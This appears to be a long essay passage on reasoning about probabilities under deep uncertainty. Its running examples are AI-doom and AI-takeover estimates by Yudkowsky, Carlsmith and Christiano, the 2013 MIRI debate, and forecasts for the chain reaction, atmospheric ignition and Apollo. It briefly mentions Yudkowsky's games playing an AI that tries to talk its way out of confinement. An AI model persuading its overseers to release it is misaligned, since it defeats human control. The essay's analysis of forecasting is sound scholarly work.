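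Steele and Stefánsson accept that new possibilities can upset a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably. They give counterexamples to the rule that the old hypotheses should keep their ratios, a question they also take up in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. The rule could fail in a simple medical case. A doctor has a patient with a fever and a rash, and thinks dengue far more likely than flu because flu rarely causes a rash. A nurse then mentions that the patient has just changed his washing powder. The rash no longer counts much against flu, so flu becomes more likely relative to dengue. Wenmackers and Romeijn could answer that "flu with a reaction to washing powder" is a new hypothesis and that "flu alone" keeps its old ratio to dengue. That is formally correct, but the doctor wants to know whether the patient has flu, with or without a reaction to washing powder.

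de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails and that ordinary Bayesianism can cope with new ideas. On this view, becoming aware of a possibility means being able to tell apart things that one had previously lumped together. The inspector always had some credence in "something else", and she has now divided it more finely.

People can also predict that they will think of new possibilities without predicting which, and in favourable cases they can put a number on that prediction. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only members of their species in her net. By a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited in part to Alan Turing, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught, a catch-all for every missing species, is about 12%. The method assumes that each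 butterfly is a random draw from the same population, and threats to humanity don't arrive that way. Even when it works, it gives only the probability of a surprise, and a forecaster of human survival also needs to know how likely the surprise is to kill everyone.

### What "unstable" means

Yudkowsky said that his probability would be wildly unstable, and a probability can be unstable without being wrong. Two people might each give a new kind of project a 10% chance of success. One treats her opinion as worth ten notional cases, with one success among them. The other treats his as worth 1,000 cases with 100 successes. They then watch a real attempt:

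| | Worth 10 cases | Worth 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 10% |
| After one success | 18.2% | 10.09% |
| After one failure | 9.1% | 9.99% |

Two people who estimate the chance of success at one in ten and 100 in 1,000 have given the same number, and they should pay the same price for a single bet on the first attempt. But the first person would learn more from the result, since a success would raise their estimate to two in eleven and the other person's only to 101 in 1,001.

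Keynes discussed this difference in 1921. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but it always adds to the "weight" of the argument, by which he meant roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind it. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a related measure, which he called resilience. It equals 1 minus the largest change in your credence that could come from learning any one item on a chosen list. If the list contains only the result of the next attempt, the resilience is about 0.918 for the first person and 0.999 for the second.

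A credence can have a lot of weight, in that strong evidence supports it, without being resilient to new evidence. Someone who has thoroughly shuffled a full pack has excellent evidence that the chance of the top card being the ace of spades is one in 52. Hearing about other shuffles would hardly change this credence, but it will jump to 0 or 1 as soon as she turns the card over. Yudkowsky's estimate seems to have been unstable in a more troubling way, because it could change just because he thought of something new.

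### Tomorrow's credence today

An unstable credence may look like no credence at all, but knowing how it might swing is enough to calculate it. Suppose you expect to read a report that will leave you with a credence of either 1% or 60%, and you think the two equally likely. Your credence now should be

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%.

Today's credence in a hypothesis H should equal the average of the credences you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. This follows from the rules of probability, because P(H) is the sum, over all possible results, of the probability of each result multiplied by P(H given that result). If your credence is 10% now, you can give only about a 15% chance to a result that would raise it to 60%.

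The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in his 2023 essay "Predictable Updating About AI Risk". He had noticed that people became much more worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected it to be better. In his example, someone thinks that GPT-6, then hypothetical, is 80% likely to be "scary smart". She would give doom a 50% chance if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her credence in doom today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if she only asks herself how worried she feels while the model is still far away and abstract, she may say 10%.

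Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he had put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5% and the probability of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, the risk he should have expected to assign once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, so he concluded that his 5% was too low.

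The averaging rule also limits large increases. If your credence is p and you think there is a chance q that it will rise to at least x times p, the average of your future credences is at least q × x × p. That average has to equal p, so q can't exceed 1/x. A person at 1% should give herself at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith tries this on a figure of one in five million for AI doom that he attributes to Thorstad. Anyone who holds it must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that takes them to 0.2%. (Thorstad later called the figure too generous, and doubted that estimating the risk made good methodological sense.)

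It can still be reasonable to expect to become more worried. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. You will learn whether the waterfall exists a mile before you would reach it. There is an 80% chance that your credence will then rise to 10% and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%.

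The rule assumes that you trust your later self. A nervous flyer who expects to feel certain of a crash during take-off, for example, should not raise her credence in a crash now. The rule also assumes that you can already describe what you might learn, and unknown unknowns break that assumption. Steele and Stefánsson defend an extension, "Awareness Reflection", for people who expect to think of new possibilities, and they support it with a Dutch book argument. If they are right, someone who expects his estimate to swing because of ideas he hasn't had yet should still set it at the average of the values it may later take. Yudkowsky's instability would then be a reason to look for those ideas, but not to deny having an estimate.

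### The same person on different days

Some estimates change without any new evidence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose estimates people often quote, wrote in 2023 that he might give a bad outcome a 50% probability one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

This range is smaller than it sounds, since 33% and 66% differ by only about 6 decibels in log odds, or a factor of four in the odds. Christiano could also easily remove the variation by reporting his average, as one reader suggested he should. If he would settle on 50% after reflection, giving one of the three figures at random adds only about 0.018 to an expected Brier penalty of 0.25.

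Paul Christiano's published figures vary, mostly because they are answers to different questions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation, and added "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed 10% or 20% for the same quantity. In 2023 he gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover and 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. The earlier figures are losses of expected value and the 2023 figures are probabilities, so they can be consistent. If a takeover would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value, a 22% chance of one would make the future about 20% worse in expectation. Someone who saw only the numbers 10, 22 and 46 might think he had become far more pessimistic.

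### A range in place of a number

Many philosophers think a single credence misrepresents thin evidence, even if it comes with a measure of its resilience. They recommend an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.1% to 50%. Someone with this set of probabilities prefers one option to another if it is better on every value in the set, and may choose either if the better option depends on which value is used.

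The philosopher James Joyce defended this approach in a 2010 paper, "A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making". He holds that beliefs should be as definite as the evidence, but no more. Suppose you know nothing about how a coin is biased. If you treat every possible bias as equally likely, you must assign a probability of exactly 1 in 101 to getting 50 heads in 100 tosses, and the same probability to any other number, such as 3 or 97. Knowing nothing about the bias doesn't justify such a specific opinion, and you can avoid committing to it by using a set of probabilities.

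The philosopher Adam Elga objected in the same year that imprecise probabilities allow plainly bad choices. His argument works for the range from 0.1% to 50% with suitable stakes. Let the event be that a named panel announces by 2050 that someone has built a Friendly AI, so that there will be people around to settle the bets. You learn that you will get two offers, one just after the other:

| | Panel announces it | Panel does not |
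|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose $35 | win $15 |
| Second bet | win $40 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

The first bet is favourable if the probability is below 30%, and the second if it is above 20%, so anyone with a single credence will accept at least one of them. But some members of your committee are above 30% and others are below 20%, so they disagree about each bet, and you may refuse both even though taking both would guarantee you $5.

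You could avoid this by planning ahead, because every member of the committee prefers taking both bets to taking neither. Elga asks why such a plan should still bind you after you have refused the first bet. The second bet is now the same as it would be for a stranger who was never offered the first, and if the stranger may refuse it, it is hard to see why you may not. Defenders can reply that people often have good reason to stick to a plan, and that you have only missed a gain, not been tricked into a loss. Elga's case is therefore less damaging than a Dutch book, but it shows that a person with imprecise credences has to evaluate her choices together as well as one at a time.

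How the range responds to evidence may be a bigger problem. Suppose you start with 0.1% to 50% and observe something that every member of the committee considers ten times more likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Each member's odds go up tenfold, and the range becomes about 1% to 91%, but its width in log odds is still 30 decibels. Evidence can narrow the range only if the members disagree about how strong the evidence is.

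They do disagree if they are learning from repeated cases. If the member at 0.1% and the member at 50% each give their starting estimate the weight of ten notional cases, they will be only 5 percentage points apart after 90 real cases. But a set meant to represent deep ignorance should arguably also include members that respond more slowly to evidence. If one of them gives 50% the weight of a million notional cases, 100 failures in a row will lower its estimate only to 49.995%. If the set has no limit on these weights, its upper end will stay at 50% forever. The range can narrow only if someone excludes the members that respond most slowly, and the evidence does not determine where to draw the line, just as it did not determine which single number to choose.

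*Unawareness as a computational constraint* argues that unknown unknowns don't require ranges of probabilities. It treats a failure to think of a possibility as a limit on computation. Precise credences can still represent the uncertainty that remains, however vast it may be, and any instability in the estimates. This fits the averaging rule, although the rule can't help someone who has no idea how far her credence might move.

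Some ranges of probabilities would narrow with evidence from repeated cases, but human extinction offers no repeated cases. A person who starts with a range from 0.1% to 50% may well have the same range decades later. In 2011 Yudkowsky said he would turn to other work if the chance of badly made AI wiping us out was under 1%. That threshold lies inside the range, so the range would permit him either to carry on or to stop.

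## Estimating the success of something you are trying to do

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for calling his estimate unstable: unknown unknowns and his own choices. Better knowledge would help with the first problem, but the second would remain even if he understood AI perfectly, because he would still have to decide what to do with his time.

Suppose that the founder of a small institute is choosing among three plans and will follow exactly one of them. The chance that the institute's work leads to a Friendly AI is then

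P(success) = Σ P(success given plan) × P(plan),

where Σ means that he adds up the products for all the plans. Here are some invented numbers:

| Plan | P(plan) | P(success given plan) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a large team | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Work alone | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Give up and publish his notes | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The total probability is 1.67%. If he decides this afternoon to hire the team, it rises to 3%, and if he gives up, it falls to 0.1%. His decision alone makes a thirtyfold difference between those two figures, without anyone learning anything about AI.

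An onlooker can fill in the P(plan) column from the founder's past behaviour. The founder's own entry is less clear, because the plan is up to him. Some philosophers think he should leave the column blank.

### Betting on your own order

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people don't have probabilities for actions under their own control. Hájek quotes and answers his argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. The argument starts from the idea that you can tell a person's credence from the bets they will accept.

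Suppose you are choosing a wine, and having white rather than red is worth $2 to you. Someone offers you a $97 ticket that pays $100 if you order red. You buy it and order red, because the $3 profit is more than the $2 you give up. If the ticket had instead cost $1 and paid $2, you would have turned it down, because a $1 profit isn't enough. If these were ordinary bets, the first choice would put your credence in ordering red at 97% or more, and the second would put it at 50% or less. No credence fits both choices, because you based them on the profits and ignored the odds.

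Isaac Levi, who taught philosophy at Columbia University, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) considers someone who can do either *a* or *b* and prefers *a*. If she is offered a ticket that pays $100 if she does *a*, then at any price below $100 she does best to buy it and do *a*, because she is then sure to collect. Her fair price is therefore $100, and if fair prices measure credence, she is certain that she will do *a*. But Levi holds that anyone choosing between two options must regard both as serious possibilities. If she is certain that she will do *a*, she has only one option left, so there is no decision to which she could apply the rules of rational choice.

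Levi's conclusion is milder than the slogan philosophers know it by, "deliberation crowds out prediction". He lets the chooser be certain that she will take one of the options on her list. He claims only that giving each option a probability would be useless to her in choosing, not that she would contradict herself by doing so.

### Two replies

Levi was answering the Swedish philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz, whose *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) had criticised both arguments. Rabinowicz pointed out that a person may be willing to buy the ticket and do *a* as a package, but unwilling to buy the ticket if she has any doubt that she will then do *a*. If the ticket costs $100, she cannot gain anything by buying it and may lose the $100. Levi replied that someone with this doubt does not fully control whether she does *a*, and that his thesis covers only options a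 person controls.

With this reply, the thesis still holds for choices like ordering wine, but it loses most of its relevance to large projects. You can order red simply by deciding to, but the founder can't make himself work on the same problem in 2045 by deciding to today. He may lose heart, his staff may leave and his donors may stop giving. Only the next step of a twenty-year plan is fully up to him, so P(plan) is mostly an ordinary forecast, even by Levi's standard.

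Hájek rejects the thesis altogether, and denies that fair prices always measure credence. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he held a ticket paying a million dollars if he did, he would probably still be awake at 5 a.m. The ticket would affect whether he fell asleep, so its price wouldn't measure how confident he was without it. A ticket on your own wine order would likewise affect what you order.

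He also thinks people plainly have such credences. While choosing a wine, you can judge that you are more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two job offers becomes more likely to accept one when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even if she hasn't finished thinking. A rational chooser can be sure that she will pick the best option while still working out which one it is, which answers Levi's worry that she would have nothing left to choose.

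Hájek's most useful objection here is that if you can't have a credence in what you will choose while you are deciding, you also can't have one in some of the outcomes that depend on your choice. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence in going to Iraq, he can't have one in his wife worrying either. By the same reasoning, a founder who thought that human survival depended on his plan could have no credence in human survival until he had made up his mind. Hájek treats this kind of result as a reason to reject the thesis. Someone who accepted the result could use it to defend Yudkowsky's refusal to give a number, but only while Yudkowsky was still deciding.

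*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) suggests that the two sides often disagree only about words. According to the paper, the thesis holds if a credence is defined by betting behaviour, as Ramsey defined it, but fails under a trivial extension of his model. This fits the wine example, where the two tickets show that bets can't measure your credence that you'll order red, but whether you have one anyway depends on what you count as a credence.

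### What a blank column would leave

If Spohn and Levi are right, the founder has to leave P(plan) blank. He can still say that his overall chance lies between 0.1% and 3%, because an average can't fall outside the range of the figures that go into it. He can also fill in the column for P(success given plan), which is all he needs to compare his plans.

Textbooks define P(success given plan) as P(success and plan) divided by P(plan), so if P(plan) has no value, the conditional probability is undefined too. Hájek has long argued, partly because of such gaps, that conditional probabilities don't depend on this formula. One can measure them directly with a ticket that pays $100 if the plan succeeds and is refunded if the founder never adopts the plan. Levi's ban doesn't apply to this ticket because it covers only unconditional probabilities.

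The fact that success depends on your own choices is therefore no reason to withhold a conditional estimate, such as "if ten of us work on this for twenty years, the chance is 3%". To justify withholding one, Yudkowsky would have needed his other reason, which was that he couldn't guess whether the problem was beyond human ability.

The thesis also leaves onlookers free to give probabilities to every plan, but an onlooker who publishes her estimate can affect the outcome. Suppose the founder can hire his team only if donors think he has at least a 1% chance, and will otherwise give up. If an expert announces 0.1%, the donors stay away and 0.1% is correct. If she announces 3%, they pay for the team and 3% is correct. Either forecast will be accurate if people believe it, so she can't use accuracy to choose between them. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore give very different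 estimates.

If a founder reads every forecast of his behaviour and does the opposite, any published forecast will be wrong, but a forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping her prediction private. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the more general claim that full information about a person and her situation will not always be enough to predict a free choice, even if she does not choose at random.

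### Believing against the odds

If donors' beliefs can change the odds, so can the founder's own. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, thought that people are sometimes justified in believing more than the evidence supports, because their belief can affect the outcome. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", an essay he reprinted in *The Will to Believe* (1897), he imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. The climber's confidence helps him make it, because if he doubted himself he would hesitate and fall.

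Suppose the climber's chance of making the jump rises linearly with his confidence, from 30% if he is sure he will fall to 60% if he is sure he will make it. His confidence matches his actual chance only at 43% (the solution of x = 0.3 + 0.3x). If he could make himself certain of success, his chance would rise by 17 percentage points to 60%, though he would overestimate it by 40. He should probably do so, since he has to jump anyway. But a researcher has other things she could do with the next twenty years, and an inflated estimate could lead her to choose the wrong one.

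In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić defends a different departure from the evidence. Someone who resolves to give up smoking knows that most people who try fail. Marušić argues that if quitting is up to her, she may base her belief that she will quit on her good reasons for quitting, without first consulting the failure rate, because she has to decide whether to quit and not merely observe whether she does. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding. Neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you that they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go, but you have not decided to. Deciding to go would also give you a view of your future, but you would base that view on your reasons for going.

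Even if Marušić is right, his argument applies mainly to P(plan). Giving up smoking just means not smoking, so a person who sticks to her plan has succeeded. But the founder can stick to his plan for twenty years and still fail, because whether a workable design exists isn't up to him, and his reasons for wanting one aren't evidence that one exists.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul discuss a situation closer to his in "Grit" (2019), that of people who pursue long and difficult goals. They argue that such a person may reasonably demand more contrary evidence than a detached observer would before she lowers her estimate of success, since otherwise she would abandon most hard projects after the first few setbacks. She still has to respond to the evidence eventually. In the earlier example, she would treat her 10% as if it were based on 1,000 cases when she has seen only ten. This may help her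 persevere, but it gives a donor, who doesn't need to persevere, no reason to adopt her estimate.

Yudkowsky allowed himself less unearned confidence than any of them. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he demands that people set out to win rather than to try, but says this shouldn't add "one iota" to their true estimate of success. He wanted them to keep in mind every reason to expect failure, since a researcher who forgets why a problem looks impossible will seize on a false solution. Confidence can only help someone making the leap, but unearned confidence would hardly have helped the founder's team notice a mistake in a design.

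But the same essay says that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. If so, an honest estimate of 1% could harm the work, much as doubt harms the climber. Yudkowsky's answer was to expect neither sure defeat nor sure victory and to put up with the tension. He was describing his own experience, and he offered no evidence that others could do the same. The approach didn't always work for him, and he writes that he made a desperate effort in his last games as the AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, but lost.

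### Heroic probabilities

The question came up again in 2013, when a LessWrong reader asked why Yudkowsky and others thought his institute, by then called MIRI, had a medium probability of success. In the discussion, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky's main opponent was Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI.

Yudkowsky's first answer was that almost nobody else was working on the problem. He wrote that it's hard to add much to a rope that many people are pulling, but that this was "not a well-tugged rope". A commenter called Furcas replied that this was a reason to expect progress but not success, because the institute had only one attempt and was racing against people with an easier task. This seems right, because an extra researcher is more valuable on a neglected problem whether the chance of success is 10% or one in a million.

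The participants also had two different events in mind. For Yudkowsky, the most obvious success was building a Friendly AI, but he said he would also be satisfied if later historians judged that the institute had mattered. Furcas thought that if the future went well, the chance that the institute had been valuable was more than 10% and perhaps 50%. If the future had only a 5% chance of going well, the 50% estimate would give an overall chance of 2.5%. Shulman was discussing the chance that the institute would make the difference between catastrophe and survival. He took a "medium" chance to mean something like 10% and thought that was much too high. He still considered the institute worth funding, just as a malaria laboratory can be worth funding even if it probably won't invent the vaccine.

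Asked again why he thought the odds weren't low, Yudkowsky said that he did not know how to estimate "heroic probabilities". He knew of no evenhanded rule for telling humanity "you can't do that" that wouldn't also rule out Google, Apple and the three to five lesser "impossibilities" he had achieved himself. One was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a hugely popular piece of fan fiction that he began in 2010 and used to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He complained that the outside view can't be used to distinguish between "the possible impossible and the impossible impossible".

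Someone, evidently Shulman, replied to Yudkowsky's remark about Google and Apple that statistics on start-ups don't rule them out. Combining those statistics with the founders' experience and the judgement of leading venture capitalists would have given Apple a medium chance of a fairly nice success and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous one. Google's founders committed themselves heavily only after they had an algorithm that investors could see was valuable. Yudkowsky had also picked both companies after the fact, from a large field of start-ups that most people have never heard of.

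Arithmetic supports Shulman. If 5,000 start-ups each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success, we should expect about five to succeed, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. We can therefore believe that any given founder will probably not succeed on that scale and still expect companies like Apple to exist. This reasoning doesn't give Yudkowsky the rule he needed, under which Apple would have had practically no chance.

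He was right that you can't tell from such a rule which of the 5,000 will succeed. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance is well calibrated but doesn't help an investor choose among them. She can improve her forecasts with better evidence about each founder, and Yudkowsky's critics wanted forecasters to use such evidence. One critic recalled that before Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg was clearly the person he knew with the most entrepreneurial potential.

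The weak point of the comparison is that start-ups usually sell things known to be possible. A Friendly AI might have no workable design, or none that humans can find, and we can't estimate how likely that is from any amount of data on start-ups. Shulman's figures are a counterexample to the claim that outsiders can't estimate the success of ambitious projects at all, but they don't provide an estimate for Friendly AI.

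### Counting the failures

Yudkowsky's own record was more relevant evidence, but Shulman said Yudkowsky was citing only half of it. For the other half, Shulman listed a programming language called Flare, a theory of general intelligence called LOGI, a plan to reach the singularity through open-source software, a commercial software project, problems in managing the institute, and an attempt to build a non-Friendly AI before a nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky had expected by 2015. Even in recruiting, Yudkowsky had tried several methods, most of which wasted time, before the fan fiction worked. Shulman also asked when Yudkowsky had predicted the fan fiction's success, because he remembered hearing such claims only after readers had begun to like it.

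Suppose that one person in 100 is exceptional and succeeds at half of all very hard projects, while everyone else succeeds at one in 20. Bayes' rule then gives these results for somebody whose projects were all equally hard:

| Record counted | Chance that he is exceptional | Chance that his next project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| Three successes | 91% | 46% |
| Three successes and six failures | 18% | 13% |

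The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the successes still matter when the failures are counted. Shulman agreed that repeated success should raise one's opinion of a person's hidden abilities and not be put down to luck. However, leaving out the failures more than triples the forecast. Both forecasts also apply only to another project of the same difficulty. Yudkowsky said that Friendly AI was harder than anything he had solved, so the chance should be lower than 13%, though we can't tell from this record how much lower.

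Yudkowsky gave another example of success against the odds. He had thought that Quixey, a start-up building a search engine for apps, was doomed, while his colleague Michael Vassar said it would succeed because its founder would succeed at anything. By 2013 Quixey had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, and he called the judgement in Vassar's favour "already finalized". Shulman answered that he had heard Vassar praise a number of people and projects this way, and that most had not done as well as Quixey. Quixey shut down in 2017.

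### A test they could not agree on

Shulman suspected that Yudkowsky's confidence came more from motivation than from evidence. He recalled Yudkowsky answering questions about probability by saying that he needed to believe in success to work productively. Yudkowsky denied that he would ever say this, which would have contradicted his 2008 advice. Anna Salamon, a colleague who had been present, wrote that he had never plainly endorsed a false belief, but she remembered him saying something like it would be hard to do top research on such problems while estimating a 1% chance of success. Her version fits the 2008 essay, in which he also worried about people who expect to fail. It still gives donors a reason to discount his figure, since someone who finds it hard to work with a low estimate has a motive not to look for one.

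Yudkowsky said the question annoyed him because it was "wasted motion" and forced him to appear arrogant. He thought it perfectly reasonable to go ahead and let others debate the probabilities afterwards. Another participant pointed out that the estimates were useful to people choosing which of several efforts to support. Both were right about their own position, since Yudkowsky had largely made his decision and donors still had to make theirs. In reply to a similar point, Yudkowsky said donors could compare the plausibility of different efforts without absolute numbers. That works for dividing a fixed sum among projects with the same goal, but not for choosing between funding Friendly AI and fighting malaria.

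Yudkowsky then challenged Shulman to name the first goal he thought Yudkowsky couldn't achieve, so that achieving it would refute the outside view. Shulman said he would stop complaining if a small team at the institute produced two advances as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a widely used method for reasoning about cause and effect. Yudkowsky answered that it would be wrong to publish such results, because they would help people build dangerous AI. Shulman next proposed that independent AI researchers judge the output of the institute's workshops, with its source hidden from them as far as possible. Yudkowsky called evaluation by academics a terrible test for anything not backed by overwhelming evidence, and did not expect to pass it before the end of the world.

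Yudkowsky's challenge was fair, because a sceptic who would never change his mind has stopped using evidence. But Shulman proposed two tests in response, and Yudkowsky did not accept either or offer another that outsiders could check. Outsiders therefore had no usable support for his claim to beat the base rates.

Later events have not shown which estimate was better. In 2020 the institute said that the main research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed, and in 2024 it gave priority to policy and public communication over technical research. Even a final failure would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because failure was 99% likely if the chance of success was 1% and 90% likely if it was 10%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

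### *Hero Licensing*

In 2017 Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue set in 2010. A younger Eliezer is planning his Harry Potter story, and a sceptic called Pat doubts that he is entitled to expect it to do so well. A Masked Stranger, who knows what will happen over the next few years, tells Eliezer that people say the word "arrogance" a lot when he talks like this, and that he doesn't fully understand why. Yudkowsky attributes the reaction to social status. Pat hears a forecast of great success as a claim to a rank that Eliezer has not earned. Yudkowsky blames "modest epistemology", his name for the habit of distrusting your own judgement whenever it implies that you could do better than other people.

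He may well be right about why such forecasts irritate people. If founders hide their high estimates to avoid seeming arrogant, their silence isn't evidence that their estimates are low. A participant in the 2013 discussion had similarly complained that the rule against publicly claiming to be exceptional gets in the way of honest conversation.

But Pat's motives don't affect how many stories fail. In 2013 Shulman had used evidence about the particular person, which Yudkowsky said the outside view forbids, and had not relied on status. He said he had recognised four years earlier that readers liked Yudkowsky's writing, and had himself recommended recruiting Olympiad contestants. The dialogue also repeats the selection that Shulman had objected to, because Yudkowsky wrote it after the story had succeeded, so readers know from the start that Pat is wrong. If he had set it in the year he began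 work on Flare, Pat would have been right.

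## Numbers given in advance for unprecedented engineering

A forecast picked out after it has come true, as with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, proves little. Figures given before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence. Physicists and engineers have given a few such figures for things nobody had done before, including a nuclear chain reaction and a landing on the Moon.

### Fermi's ten per cent

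In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with a neutron. He thought the fragments must give off neutrons. If there were enough of them, they would split more nuclei and release more neutrons, and this chain reaction might power a bomb.

In *Reminiscences* (1968), a memoir taken from tape recordings, Szilard recalls asking the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it.

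Fermi gave no method, so the figure was presumably his judgement as a physicist. Szilard and Walter Zinn settled half of the question within weeks. On 3 March they looked for the neutrons at Columbia University and found them in an afternoon. The chain reaction took longer. Szilard and Fermi believed that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain one, until a visitor, George Placzek, told them they were wrong. Szilard then turned to graphite, and Fermi's team got a pile of uranium and graphite to work in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

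Szilard's argument about the fragments was a good reason to go well above Fermi's ten per cent, at least for the neutrons, but we can't infer from the outcome how far above. Szilard had been looking for a suitable element since 1933, and had wrongly suspected beryllium and then indium. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he couldn't make it work. Anyone who had counted past attempts a month later would have found only failures. Fermi, who had thought of the chain reaction independently, took a ten per cent chance seriously enough to set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons.

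### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the world. The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project, was alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark attributed to him, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance.

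Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger, the reaction dies out. When they didn't know a quantity, they used the most dangerous value they could defend. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then the losses were larger at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, completely burned, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

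The report gives no probability. Its summary calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but its last paragraph says only that it would be unreasonable to expect one. That paragraph also recommends more work, because the argument is complex and the experimental basis is poor.

The figure of "three in a million" comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton. She reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. On this account, three in a million was the most risk Compton would accept, but later writers repeated it as the risk itself. The figure could not have come from the 1946 report, because comparing energy gains and losses doesn't yield a probability.

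Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected any number for the chance that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview, quoted on a physics forum by a user called undefined314, he said Konopinski had shown that this was "incredibly impossible".

Bethe and Compton can both be right because they were answering different questions. If the physics was right, ignition was impossible. But somebody also has to judge how likely the physics is to be wrong, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and that probability can't be exactly zero. To cause ignition, an oversight like the one before the Castle Bravo test would have had to overcome both the factor of 1.6 and the gap between six kilograms and a thousand tonnes. Three in a million may therefore be too high, though nobody can derive a better figure from the report.

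### Less than one chance in twenty of reaching the Moon

*The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an IEEE Spectrum article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, reports the best-known estimate for the Apollo programme. NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth, and General Electric put it at "less than 5 percent". NASA's Administrator feared that the number could do irreparable harm if it became public, and he disbanded the effort. NASA avoided numerical risk assessment for years afterwards.

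The evidence for this story is thin. The figure comes from Haggai Cohen, a former NASA deputy chief engineer, who was recalling it about twenty years later. Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability, confirmed to Bell and Esch that NASA had thrown the study out, but they don't quote him on the number. NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces the episode with "Legend has it". In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones repeats the 5%, but he took it from the Spectrum article and credits the analysis to NASA itself. He also quotes an estimate that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. With crews of three, that is ten crews lost for each one that returned, or a success rate of about 9%.

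If the story is true, the method probably explains why the figure was so low. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report that some calculations for Apollo greatly overestimated the chance of failure because they used conservative estimates for the subsystems. Suppose a mission needs 30 subsystems to work, and each is 99% reliable and fails independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If a cautious analyst enters 90% for each one instead, the result falls to 0.90³⁰, or 4%.

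Konopinski and his colleagues also chose pessimistic values, which strengthened their case, because a fire that can't spread even under the worst assumptions can't spread at all. But estimating a probability from the worst assumptions gives a wrong number, with no indication of how wrong it is.

Other Apollo figures were much higher. A contributor to a forum thread, *Apollo 11's chance of failure*, cites a 1996 paper by the reliability engineer Joseph Fragola that estimates the chance of success at 0.88 for the Saturn V rocket, 0.90 for the command module and 0.95 for the lunar module. Their product is 0.75, which means a one in four chance of failure. If both accounts are accurate, people studying the same programme put the chance of success at 75% and at under 5%.

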